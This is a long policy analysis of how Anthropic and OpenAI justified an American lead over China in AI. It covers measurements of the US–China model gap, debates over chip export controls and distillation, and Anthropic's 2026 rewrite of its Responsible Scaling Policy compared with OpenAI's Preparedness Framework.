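Anthropic's wish to keep America ahead was on record by July 2023, nearly three years before Mythos Preview, so Mythos Preview can explain only why the company became more urgent about it. The timing does less to support Amodei's claim that slowing down is untenable. He based that claim on "the last few years", in which American politicians had indeed rejected most restraints on AI. But his main reason was that autocracies would keep going and nobody could stop them, and that was equally true when he told the Senate that a substantial slowdown might be necessary.

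Anthropic's argument is not very sensitive to evidence, because strong and weak Chinese performance both led to the same policy. In the May paper, Anthropic treated China's shortage of chips as an opportunity to lock in a lead, and China's nearly competitive models as a reason to close loopholes before the lead disappeared. Anthropic has a partial defence, because it attributed China's good models to smuggled chips, foreign data centres and distillation. If Chinese laboratories drew level without any of these, its case for chip controls would be much weaker, though it has not said that it would then change its mind. The claim about slowing down is more sensitive to evidence, since a reliable way to verify an agreement with China would remove Amodei's main objection. From September 2026, Anthropic supported a slowdown on condition that China did not get ahead.

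Amodei has acknowledged the conflict between his aims but not the change in his position. He wrote in a January essay that taking time to build AI safely was in "genuine tension" with keeping democracies ahead, which is franker than anything Altman wrote about the same problem. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay "entirely consistent" with Amodei's earlier statements and work. He is right about Amodei's wish for a lead, but he overlooks the slowdown Amodei had told the Senate might be necessary and Amodei's warning at OpenAI in 2017 about an arms race.

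The June essay has a similar gap. Amodei proposed that frontier models undergo compulsory testing, as aircraft do, and that the government be able to block unsafe ones. He explained that the risks had been too unclear for such rules in 2023 and 2024, so Anthropic had concluded that companies should only have to disclose their safety procedures and test results. But in July 2023 he had compared AI models to cars and aircraft and suggested that Congress make them pass safety tests before release. He did not mention that suggestion in June, although it would have shown that he held this view long before Mythos Preview.

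## Did evidence of Chinese progress come before the argument or after it?

Amodei told the Senate in July 2023 that America should keep its lead in AI, and Altman made the contest with authoritarian states his main theme a year later. No Chinese company then had a model as good as the best American ones. The Chinese company DeepSeek changed the impression that China was behind with V3, released in December 2024, and R1, released the following month. On a set of tests that the research firm SemiAnalysis uses for models of that period, V3 scored 94.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was seven months older, scored 95.5. DeepSeek's success came after both men's statements, so it can't have given either of them the idea. It could still have confirmed a forecast, and the companies might have had earlier evidence of another kind.

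### Two series of dates

| Date | Evidence about China | The companies' statements |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | The government publishes a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 | Altman reportedly tells US officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" |
| October 2022 | America restricts sales of advanced chips and chip-making tools to China | |
| May and July 2023 | | Altman, then Amodei, tell the Senate that America should lead |
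| November 2023 – June 2024 | 01.AI's Yi-34B, DeepSeek-V2 and Alibaba's Qwen2 rank among the best open models | |
| July 2024 | | Altman's article in the *Washington Post* |
| October 2024 | | Amodei's entente strategy |
| 3 December 2024 | | Fortune reports that Altman backs Trump to beat China |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek V3 | |
| 6 and 13 January 2025 | | Amodei and Pottinger's article; OpenAI's blueprint |
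| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | |
| January and March 2025 | | Amodei's essay on DeepSeek; Lehane's letter to the White House |
| November 2025 – April 2026 | Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen 3.5 and DeepSeek V4 | Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January) |
| May 2026 | Estimates of the gap range from four to eight months | Anthropic's paper on 2028 |
| July – October 2026 | Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro | Anthropic supports a conditional slowdown (September) |

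Evidence of China's ambition came before the argument, since its national plan was public six years before either company's chief executive testified. Evidence that Chinese companies could build models near the frontier came mostly after it. The American chip controls of October 2022 show that officials in Washington already treated chips as strategic, so both companies were joining an existing policy debate, but the controls don't measure Chinese progress.

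The Chinese models of 2023–24 are the best candidates for evidence that the companies could have used but didn't. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 reported that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one, on a popular ranking based on users' votes, fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. By the summer of 2024, someone who followed Chinese AI closely could have pointed to DeepSeek-V2 or Qwen2. Altman named neither in the *Post* nor in an Axios interview from the same week, *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, where he said that the democratic world needed "to win here". *Sam Altman backs Donald Trump to help America defeat China* (Pringle, 2024) covered his appeal to the incoming president 23 days before DeepSeek-V3 came out.

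Amodei has a claim to some credit for foresight because he warned in his 2023 testimony that the lead needed protecting, before Chinese developers became serious competitors. But he did not predict when they would catch up. DeepSeek's models can explain why both companies made the argument more urgently in 2025, but not why they started making it.

### What OpenAI's leaders said earlier

In 2015 Altman treated China as one of several possible owners of AI, none of which he trusted to own it alone. When an interviewer pressed him on why OpenAI would share its technology with the world instead of keeping it in America, he asked how anyone would choose between "Google or the U.S. government or the Chinese government or ISIS", according to OccupySF's *OPEN AI’S PITCH TO TRUMP*. This matches OpenAI's original rationale that control by any single owner was dangerous.

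The story of the "AGI Manhattan Project" suggests that Altman used a different argument with officials two years later. Kanchwala describes one conversation with US intelligence officials in 2017, while Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* says that Altman repeated the claim from then on. Both summarise the same *New Yorker* article of April 2026, so they count as one source. Altman may have been exaggerating something real, since China published its national plan in July 2017. But the plan set broad targets for research, industry and public services, which fell far short of a crash programme to build AGI.

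The same *New Yorker* article describes a "countries plan", under which OpenAI would have raised money by playing governments against one another. Futurism quotes Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, comparing it to a "prisoner’s dilemma, where all of the nations need to give us funding" and saying that this "implicitly makes not giving us funding kind of dangerous". PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* includes a reply that the discussions were about ways to encourage cooperation between nations. The *New Yorker*, which says it reviewed documents from the time, reports that executives liked the plan and dropped it only after employees talked of resigning. The plan closely resembles the auction to governments that Amodei opposed in December 2017.

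The Wire China says American claims of a race with China to AGI began with the release of ChatGPT. If the *New Yorker* is right, Altman was making them about five years earlier. That makes it more likely that OpenAI's argument came before the evidence of Chinese progress, but it also makes it harder to argue that he began citing the Chinese threat only when he needed data centres in 2024.

### How to measure a gap

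The simplest way to express a gap in time is to take a model's score and find when a rival first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this for *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, using an index that combines many tests. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing start-up Moonshot, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September 2026. The size of the gap depends on the end date. It was 52 days on 23 October, when Moonshot began selling access to the model, and 64 days on 4 November, when it released the weights. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out.

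A gap in points shows how much better the leader is now. When Raschka wrote, the best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, which was 31 points more than K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports a gap of 3 points on another index in late October, when K3.1 Pro had 55 and Claude Opus 5.5 had 58. The two gaps aren't comparable because each index has its own scale. Even on the same index, a sudden jump by the leader widens the gap in points that day, while the gap in months grows only as time passes.

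The American government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a method borrowed from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

It then chooses the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests, and rescales ability so that an extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of 800. GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are therefore about 12.5 times V4 Pro's. V4 Pro would solve a task 89% of the time if GPT-5.5 solves it 99% of the time, 42% if GPT-5.5 solves it 90% of the time, and 7% if GPT-5.5 solves it half the time.

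This explains why GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro can look equal or far apart. Both scored 96% on a set of competition mathematics problems that had become easy. GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44% on CAISI's own test of rewriting programs in another programming language. DeepSeek's published results made V4 Pro look about as good as American models released two months before, while CAISI put it eight months behind.

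The difference is partly due to some tests being kept private. Developers can practise for a public test, and its questions can leak into the data they train on. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 sets of tests and finds that open models were 8–10 months behind on private ones but only 4–6 months behind on public ones, and that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which guards against selecting tests because their results were unflattering. But CAISI works for a government that has a preference about who wins. When NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* came out in September 2025, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates".

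The gap also depends on which skill is measured. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's general measure when Moonshot released its weights. But Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% on a joint British and American test of its ability to attack software, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. Four days earlier, Shen (2026) had reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts said K3 could narrow the overall gap to weeks.

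Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, collects its estimates in *Open-weight models*. Its October estimate for cybersecurity comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* and is based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found a gap of 4 to 7 months with Z.ai's previous model, compared with 6 to 10 months in its earlier tests.

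| Measured by | Published | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Best open and closed models, general ability | 3 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Best open and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models, cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
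| Epoch AI | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, general ability | 3 months |

Most of these estimates compare open models with closed ones, so they only roughly measure the gap between China and America. Some open models are American, and Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have begun to keep their best models private. American companies also hold back models, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, so the gap between the best unreleased models could be larger or smaller than any of these figures. Still, none of the estimates reaches 12 months, the low end of the lead that Anthropic said in May it wanted.

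### Amodei's essay on DeepSeek

R1's release in January 2025 sent Nvidia's share price down about 17%. Many people concluded that AI no longer needed so many expensive chips and that export controls had failed. About a week after the release, Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls were now "even more existentially important".

New methods and better chips lower the cost of training a model of any given ability, and Amodei guessed that this cost falls about fourfold a year. DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million to train V3, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost Anthropic a few tens of millions 9 to 12 months earlier. At Amodei's rate, a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost a third or a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be weaker than Sonnet by enough to halve the expected cost again, to about an eighth of Sonnet's. If Sonnet cost between $20 million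 and $50 million, V3 cost between a third and an eighth as much, which put it on the trend or a little behind it.

The result depends heavily on the fourfold figure. In 2020 Amodei's own team had estimated that better methods cut costs by a factor of only 1.68 a year. At that rate V3 should have cost about a third as much as Sonnet, and DeepSeek would have beaten the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $20 million. But Amodei thought progress had sped up since 2020, and the older figure left out better hardware. His 2023 testimony, given before DeepSeek became famous, included estimates for algorithms and chip speed that combine to a factor of 2.8 to 4, close to his new figure. So he probably didn't invent the trend to play down a competitor.

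The $6 million covered only the final training run. Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth around $1 billion, and guessed that the major American companies had two or three times as many. He credited DeepSeek with "genuine and impressive innovations" in V3, mostly in engineering efficiency, and thought that adding R1's reasoning had probably been very cheap. He wrote that several companies could do that for the moment because this kind of training was new and even a little of it brought large gains.

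On the controls, he argued that when AI gets cheaper, companies spend the same money, or more, on a better model, because a smarter model is worth so much. AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would therefore still need millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and he expected it in 2026 or 2027. American companies would have the chips. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead even from an equal position because it could direct more talent and money to military uses. If China did not have them, only America and its allies would have such AI for a time, and they might use it to build still better AI and make their lead last.

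Cheaper training doesn't weaken this argument if everyone can use the new methods. Suppose America has ten times as many chips as China, and DeepSeek publishes a trick that doubles what each chip can do. America still has ten times as much effective computing power. DeepSeek's success also showed that China had engineers who could make good use of more chips, so a shortage of chips mattered more than it would have if those engineers were less skilled. This is the best reason for saying the controls had become more important.

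Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by forcing engineers to do more with less, while reducing American companies' sales. Amodei answered that DeepSeek was not much shorter of chips than American companies, so scarcity had not been the main cause of its ingenuity. His reply is reasonable, but it means the controls had not yet held DeepSeek back much. He said the controls were never meant to stop China from getting tens of thousands of chips. On that view, nobody could tell whether they worked until developers needed millions.

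Amodei made one prediction that can be checked, that the gap in chips between DeepSeek and American companies would "grow greatly" with the next generation of data centres. National figures suggest he was right. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in America since 2022 and about 10% in China. The gap in ability has not grown to match. By Raschka's method, R1 was 130 days behind when it came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind.

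In the essay, Amodei also wrote that export controls were not a way to avoid competing, because companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail". A year earlier, when it launched Claude 3, Anthropic had said that working at the frontier would help it steer AI towards good outcomes. Amodei now described better American models as part of winning a contest between countries.

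### Can strong and weak results support the same policy?

Three weeks before the essay, Amodei and Pottinger had argued for stronger controls partly because China was weak. They wrote that Huawei's best AI chips were much less capable than Nvidia's and that China seemed unable to make enough of them. After DeepSeek showed that Chinese companies were strong, Amodei wanted stronger controls for that reason too. Critics can fairly ask whether any news from China would have changed his conclusion.

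In probability, if one result of a test would make a belief more likely, the opposite result must make it less likely. If someone says that good Chinese models show the need for controls, and that bad ones would have shown it equally, then the quality of the models is not evidence that controls are needed. The policy may still be right for other reasons.

Amodei can answer this objection because China's engineering skill is separate from its supply of chips. A hypothetical example shows how the two affect the value of controls.

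| Situation in China | Chance of a safe American lead without controls | With controls | Gain from controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak engineers, few chips of its own | 90% | 95% | 5 points |
| Strong engineers, few chips of its own | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| Strong engineers, plenty of chips of its own | 30% | 35% | 5 points |

Controls are most useful when China has strong engineers but needs foreign chips, so news of good Chinese engineering and news of poor Chinese chips can both support them. Amodei's two texts of January 2025 fit this pattern, since one was about Huawei's chips and the other mostly about DeepSeek's engineers. His reasoning then followed logically from a forecast that computing power would decide the contest. It could have turned out wrong, because the controls would have lost most of their value if Huawei had started making good chips in large numbers.

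Anthropic's May 2026 paper is harder to defend. In it, Anthropic called the controls "incredibly successful" and said Chinese models were close behind because of loopholes and distillation. By that reasoning, the quality of those models alone is hardly evidence against the policy. The paper's chip forecast can still be tested. It cites an analysis predicting that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. If that percentage rose sharply instead, the argument for controls would be much weaker.

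The same reasoning gives less support to OpenAI's requests. Strong Chinese engineers are a reason to restrict the chips they can buy, and perhaps to build more data centres in America, but not obviously to exempt American developers from state safety rules. In 2026 Altman himself said that Chinese companies were "near the frontier" in some areas and still behind in others, according to eWeek's *Sam Altman Calls China’s AI Rise ‘Remarkable’*.

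### Smuggled chips and copied answers

The policy depends on Anthropic's explanation of why China is close behind. Better enforcement could lengthen the lead if Chinese companies keep up mainly by evading controls and copying American models, but it will achieve less if they keep up because they are good at the work.

Some of the evidence on chips is solid. Nvidia's H100 has been illegal to sell to China since it came out, so any that DeepSeek owned must have been smuggled or bought through a front company, as Amodei pointed out. But according to the reports he cited, DeepSeek's 50,000 chips were a mix of H100s, H800s and H20s. The H800 was legal to sell to China until October 2023, and the H20 was still legal when he wrote. Nvidia said DeepSeek had complied fully with the rules.

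Larger cases have since come to light. Anthropic cites federal charges against a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others, whom prosecutors accuse of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. At the price per chip implied by Amodei's essay, that would be at most about 125,000 chips. He had thought that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. Anthropic also cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. Anthropic accurately calls this a loophole. It is legal, not smuggling, because the law covers selling the chips but not renting them remotely.

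America has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. The growth rates in Amodei's 2023 testimony imply that the effective computing behind the best models grows 6- to 20-fold a year. At that pace, a sevenfold shortage would put equally skilled Chinese developers 8 to 13 months behind. Epoch AI's general estimate is that they are 4 months behind, so foreign data centres, distillation or better engineering would have to account for the other 4 to 9 months. CAISI's estimate is 8 months, which may leave nothing more to explain. This calculation is crude, because both countries use many of their chips to serve customers rather than train models. But it means that people who believe CAISI's figures have less need of Anthropic's explanation than people who believe Raschka's.

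Distillation is harder to assess. Besides its own complaint about fraudulent accounts, Anthropic cites sources with less reason to exaggerate. A former ByteDance researcher called distillation a shortcut that spares Chinese laboratories from building their own data pipelines, and an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet called it a "back door" that they depend on. This evidence gives good reason to believe that distillation happens often, but it doesn't show how many months distillation saves.

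Anthropic has also changed its emphasis. In January 2025 Amodei took no position on reports that DeepSeek had copied Western models. He took DeepSeek at its word about how it had trained V3, and described its staff as "smart, curious researchers". In May 2026 Anthropic still credited Chinese laboratories with talent, but called distillation "systematic industrial espionage". Anthropic may have learned a great deal between those dates from investigating fraudulent accounts. It also sells the models it says others are copying, so it has a commercial reason to want the practice outlawed.

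Moonshot denies that copying explains its progress. The company says Kimi K3 improved because of original changes to its design, including new ways of training the model and handling long texts, according to the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026). The commentary adds that K3.1 Pro got better even after American companies had tightened their defences against distillation. Some people had taken the lack of strong Chinese models in the two months before K3.1 Pro's release as proof that those defences were working.

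Both inferences are weak. Two months is too short to show that Chinese companies had stalled. Even if K3.1 Pro's design was original, Moonshot could have trained it on another model's answers, gathered before the defences improved or by getting past them.

The larger gap in cybersecurity, one of the longest lags Epoch AI finds, may be a better clue. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview away from ordinary customers, so Chinese developers had less chance to copy its most advanced hacking skills. But Epoch AI found a similar lag of about seven months in a test of whether models understand how to assemble IKEA furniture, a skill no American company has tried to hide. Open models may just do worse on tests their developers didn't expect.

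If Anthropic is right about distillation, democracies have less to gain from scaling up quickly, which is part of the entente strategy. Chinese companies that learn by copying improve faster when American companies release better models, so part of each American advance soon reaches China. Blocking fraudulent accounts or limiting who can use the best models could lengthen the American lead, but releasing those models sooner would mostly give Chinese companies something better to copy.

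## February 2026: Anthropic drops its promise to stop alone

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. Until then it had promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards were not ready. It now promises to delay only when it is clearly ahead, or when every close rival can show that its own models are safe. The main reason Anthropic gave was that a company that stops on its own soon loses its place when rivals are only months behind.

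### The old rule

In the version in force until February, issued in May 2025, Anthropic set thresholds for two kinds of dangerous ability: helping people make weapons of mass destruction, and automating AI research. Each threshold called for particular safeguards, and Anthropic bound itself in three ways:

- If it could not show that a model was below a threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.
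- If it could not introduce the safeguards at once, it would use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. Failing that, it would replace the model with a weaker one or, if its security was inadequate, delete the weights.
- It would pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

Anthropic wrote these rules for the ASL-3 safeguards, which it introduced the same month. It had not worked out ASL-4 in detail, but it said a model that could dramatically speed up AI research would at least need protection against theft by states. It described the whole policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless it could keep the risk acceptable.

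A footnote weakened that commitment. Anthropic "might decide to lower" its safeguards if another developer had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangered the world. Anthropic would then admit how dangerous AI had become, including its own models, and urge the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund trace this footnote to October 2024 in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research group GovAI. The 2023 policy had allowed such a step only in an extreme emergency.

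### The new rule

In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will keep its ASL-3 protections in any case. Protection against theft by states is now a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following" such recommendations on its own.

An appendix contains three promises that depend on competitors. Two concern "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. Anthropic had earlier estimated that pace at about a 35-fold increase in effective compute per year, so such a model could bring roughly a thousandfold increase in one year.

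1. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and "clear evidence" shows that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay for as long as this takes, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
2. If "strong evidence" shows that all competitors with such models can make a strong argument of this kind, Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
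3. If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay.

In April Anthropic added that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, but outsiders could hardly ever show that it had failed to consider a pause.

Anthropic took on new duties in exchange. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and admit when its models pose significant risks, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If its case for going ahead depends heavily on what rivals are doing, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. It must also publish a list of safety goals and grade its own progress, though it says the goals "are not hard commitments".

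### A model that crosses the line

Suppose Anthropic finds during training that a new model is highly capable. The company's security would stop criminals but not a determined state. Its closest rival will probably have a similar model in three months, and Anthropic does not know how well that rival protects its models.

Under the old policy, Anthropic would have to stop until its security was good enough. It could not use the footnote's exception, because it could not say that the rival lacked equivalent safeguards. Under the new policy, it has no duty to delay, because it has neither clear evidence that its rivals are far behind nor strong evidence that they are careful. It can keep training if it explains its reasons in a Risk Report.

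| What Anthropic knows about its rivals | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| None will soon have a similar model | Stop until the safeguards are ready | Delay until it can argue strongly that the risk is contained, or until its lead is gone |
| One is three months behind, with unknown safeguards | Stop until the safeguards are ready | No duty to delay |
| One is about to have a similar model without proper safeguards | May lower its own safeguards if it admits the danger and lobbies for regulation | No duty to delay |
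| All close rivals have strong safeguards | Stop until the safeguards are ready | Delay until it matches them |

The biggest difference is in the second row. Anthropic used to have a duty to stop even when it lacked information about its rivals, but now that lack of information is enough to remove the duty. This case is probably the most common, since companies know little about each other's unreleased models. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it often won't know enough to tell which situation it is in.

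### The reasons Anthropic gave

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while others went ahead with weak safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. But Anthropic admitted in the policy that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen".

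In its announcement, Anthropic added that thresholds had proved hard to measure. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that it was high either. Longer laboratory studies did not settle the question, and by the time they ended, more powerful models were available.

Outside reviewers found the same difficulty with AI research. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace its entry-level researchers. Most of the tests had become too easy for the model, so Anthropic based this judgement mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section*. METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its finding that the risk was very low.

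Under the old policy, Anthropic was to respond to such doubts by assuming that the model had crossed the threshold. It did this in May 2025, when the safeguards came at what it called a reasonable cost. Doubt became a reason to change the policy only because the next safeguards would cost much more. Anthropic also explains the timing by saying that the doubts weakened its case for action by governments and other companies, which it had hoped to persuade by this stage. The US government had instead turned towards competitiveness and growth.

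Anthropic cited RAND to show how hard the higher safeguards were. RAND calls SL5, its highest level of security for model weights, "currently not possible". The example is less relevant than it looks because Williams and Freund equate the old policy's next standard with SL4, one level lower. SL4 may well have been out of reach, at least without a long pause, but Anthropic's announcement does not show that it was.

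Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, also justified the change by saying that the prospect of a damaging pause gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold. Sam McCandlish had warned of much the same temptation in 2023. Removing the penalty should make honest reports easier to write, but the company no longer has to act on an alarming one.

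Anthropic gave these reasons while its revenue was growing fast. It raised $30 billion that February at a valuation of about $380 billion. It was also in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge Amid Threats from the U.S* pairs the rewrite with the dispute in its headline, but the timing alone does not show that the dispute caused the rewrite, and nothing in the new policy gave the Pentagon what it wanted.

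### If it is coming anyway

A month earlier, Anthropic had published a constitution for Claude, which sets out the values it wants its models to have. In it, the company says AI might be one of the most dangerous technologies in human history and calls its own decision to build it a calculated bet. According to Business Today's *AI could be one of the most dangerous technologies in history* (2026), the company reasons that powerful AI is coming regardless, so developers focused on safety should be the ones to build it. Altman had made the same inevitability argument to Musk in 2015, with Google as the careless rival.

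The race to the top depends on rivals changing their behaviour because of what Anthropic does. If they copy its safeguards, they might also copy a pause, or at least take one seriously. The inevitability argument rests only on the assumption that rivals will keep building. By that reasoning, Anthropic has too little influence over them for a pause to do much good, and if it stopped, others would build frontier AI without it.

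The two arguments can both be true, since a race to the top can spread easy precautions without spreading demanding ones such as a pause. Anthropic's account in February fits this. Some companies had built similar filters against biological weapons, but Anthropic thought the most demanding safeguards might be impossible without collective action.

The inevitability argument also gives a company no more reason to stop as AI becomes more dangerous. Suppose five companies are building powerful AI, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. If the most careful one left, its customers and researchers would go to the others, and the chance would rise to 21%. By this argument, it should stay. It should also stay if the figures were 80% and 81%, because the argument depends only on how much the company's leaving would change the risk, which is one percentage point in both cases.

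All five companies might avoid the catastrophe by stopping together, yet each can say that the others will continue. Even the least careful company can say this sincerely if it thinks well of itself. When they all act on this argument, they help make it true that the others will continue. A company that believes its rivals will go on may still be right, and then its stopping would save nobody. But such a company has a strong reason to seek an agreement or a law that binds everyone. Williams and Freund make this point about the new policy, and think Anthropic lobbied less for strong regulation than its own reasoning implied it should.

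Anthropic's first two promises about competitors follow from this reasoning. Delay can help if nobody else will soon build the same model, or if everyone close behind is careful too. Anthropic expects neither condition to hold, and according to the inevitability argument, a pause then achieves little.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI had made its own exception for careless rivals ten months earlier. The April 2025 edition of its *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its safeguards if another developer builds or releases a dangerous system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The public announcement, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, listed the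 same conditions, but Fortune (2025) reported that critics focused on the phrase "we may adjust our requirements".

The last condition offers less protection than it seems to. Suppose safeguards were scored out of 100, OpenAI's scored 90, and a rival released a dangerous model whose safeguards scored 50. OpenAI could drop to 51 and still be more protective. If another company then released a model at 30, OpenAI could drop to 31. The requirement about overall risk should prevent this, but OpenAI would judge its own contribution, and several small contributions can add up. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI paper on such clauses, describes both a sudden collapse, in which one defector leads many companies to cut their safeguards, and a "boiling frog" effect, in which small increases in risk go unnoticed. It also notes that some harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the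 number of users. Lowering safeguards for millions of people can therefore add danger even after a competitor has done the same.

OpenAI's clause, which came six months after Anthropic broadened its footnote, was stricter. Anthropic could use its footnote when a rival was only on the way to a threshold, while OpenAI needed confirmation that the rival had acted. The difference grew in February 2026. In the invented case, OpenAI's April 2025 text would still require safeguards during development if the company rated the model "Critical", its highest level of danger. Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety, has no such requirement for that case.

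### An announced change

Anthropic was much more open about the 2026 change than about the disappearance of its earlier restraint in 2024. It published the new text and its reasons on the day the policy took effect, kept a changelog of the old versions and wrote that the approach "represents a change", and anyone can compare the two documents. It even made the change look bigger than it was by describing the old policy as binding "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same", which overlooks the footnote.

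The announcement is less direct, discussing theories of change, realistic commitments and collective action but never mentioning a pause. Anthropic had also handled the footnote badly. In the October 2024 changelog, it listed about a dozen changes but left out the broader exception, and said it was "maintaining" its commitment. Williams and Freund write that many people thought the promise to pause was binding and that Anthropic failed to correct them.

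The timing gives mixed evidence about why Anthropic changed the policy. Karnofsky had been arguing for a rewrite since February 2025, a year before the funding round, so the round cannot have given him the idea. The political climate and the difficulty of stopping state-backed thieves were already clear when he began. But Anthropic introduced ASL-3 only in May 2025, so most of its experience with ambiguous thresholds came later and can explain the final text better than the original wish to change it. The central worry, that careless rivals would overtake a company that paused, was at least as old as the 2023 policy. Since then, Anthropic had learned more about how much it would give up by keeping its promise than about whether rivals would behave as it feared.

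The change looks weakest when judged by how much Anthropic sacrificed. Anthropic had never had to pause under the old promise, and it withdrew the promise before reaching the levels at which a pause looked likely. According to dates it later gave, it first had its Mythos models, which were much stronger than those it was selling, at about the same time. An investor paying for the next generation of models would welcome the change. Anthropic did lose some of the reputation it had built on the promise by being the first to retreat. The new delay clause could also be expensive if the company ever pulled far ahead, but with competitors this close, it probably won't have to honour that clause soon.

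The new policy would oblige Anthropic to delay if there were proof that it had a large lead or that its rivals were being careful. Anthropic has some control over when that happens. In July 2026 it decided that a model would not cross the research threshold if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other factors slowed it equally. Anthropic reasons that overall progress might then continue at the same pace. This is a fair reading of a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration, but it makes the delay clauses harder to trigger.

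Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought an honest policy with more disclosure was better than a promise it would not keep. The disclosures have had some value. By August Anthropic had raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk posed by misaligned models from very low to low. It also revealed that its filters against biological weapons had not covered its human feedback platforms for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms. The stricter policy was still in force for most of those months, so a firm promise had not kept the safeguards running everywhere. But the promise gave Anthropic's staff and critics a rule to cite if the company wanted to train a dangerous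 model before it was ready. They no longer have such a rule for the case most likely to arise.

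## What the democratic-lead argument cost the companies and what it earned them

If Anthropic and OpenAI really believe that democracies must lead in AI, that belief should sometimes cost them money. On 26 February 2026, two days after Anthropic dropped its promise to stop even if its rivals did not, Amodei refused to let the American military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had threatened to blacklist the company if he refused, and it soon did.

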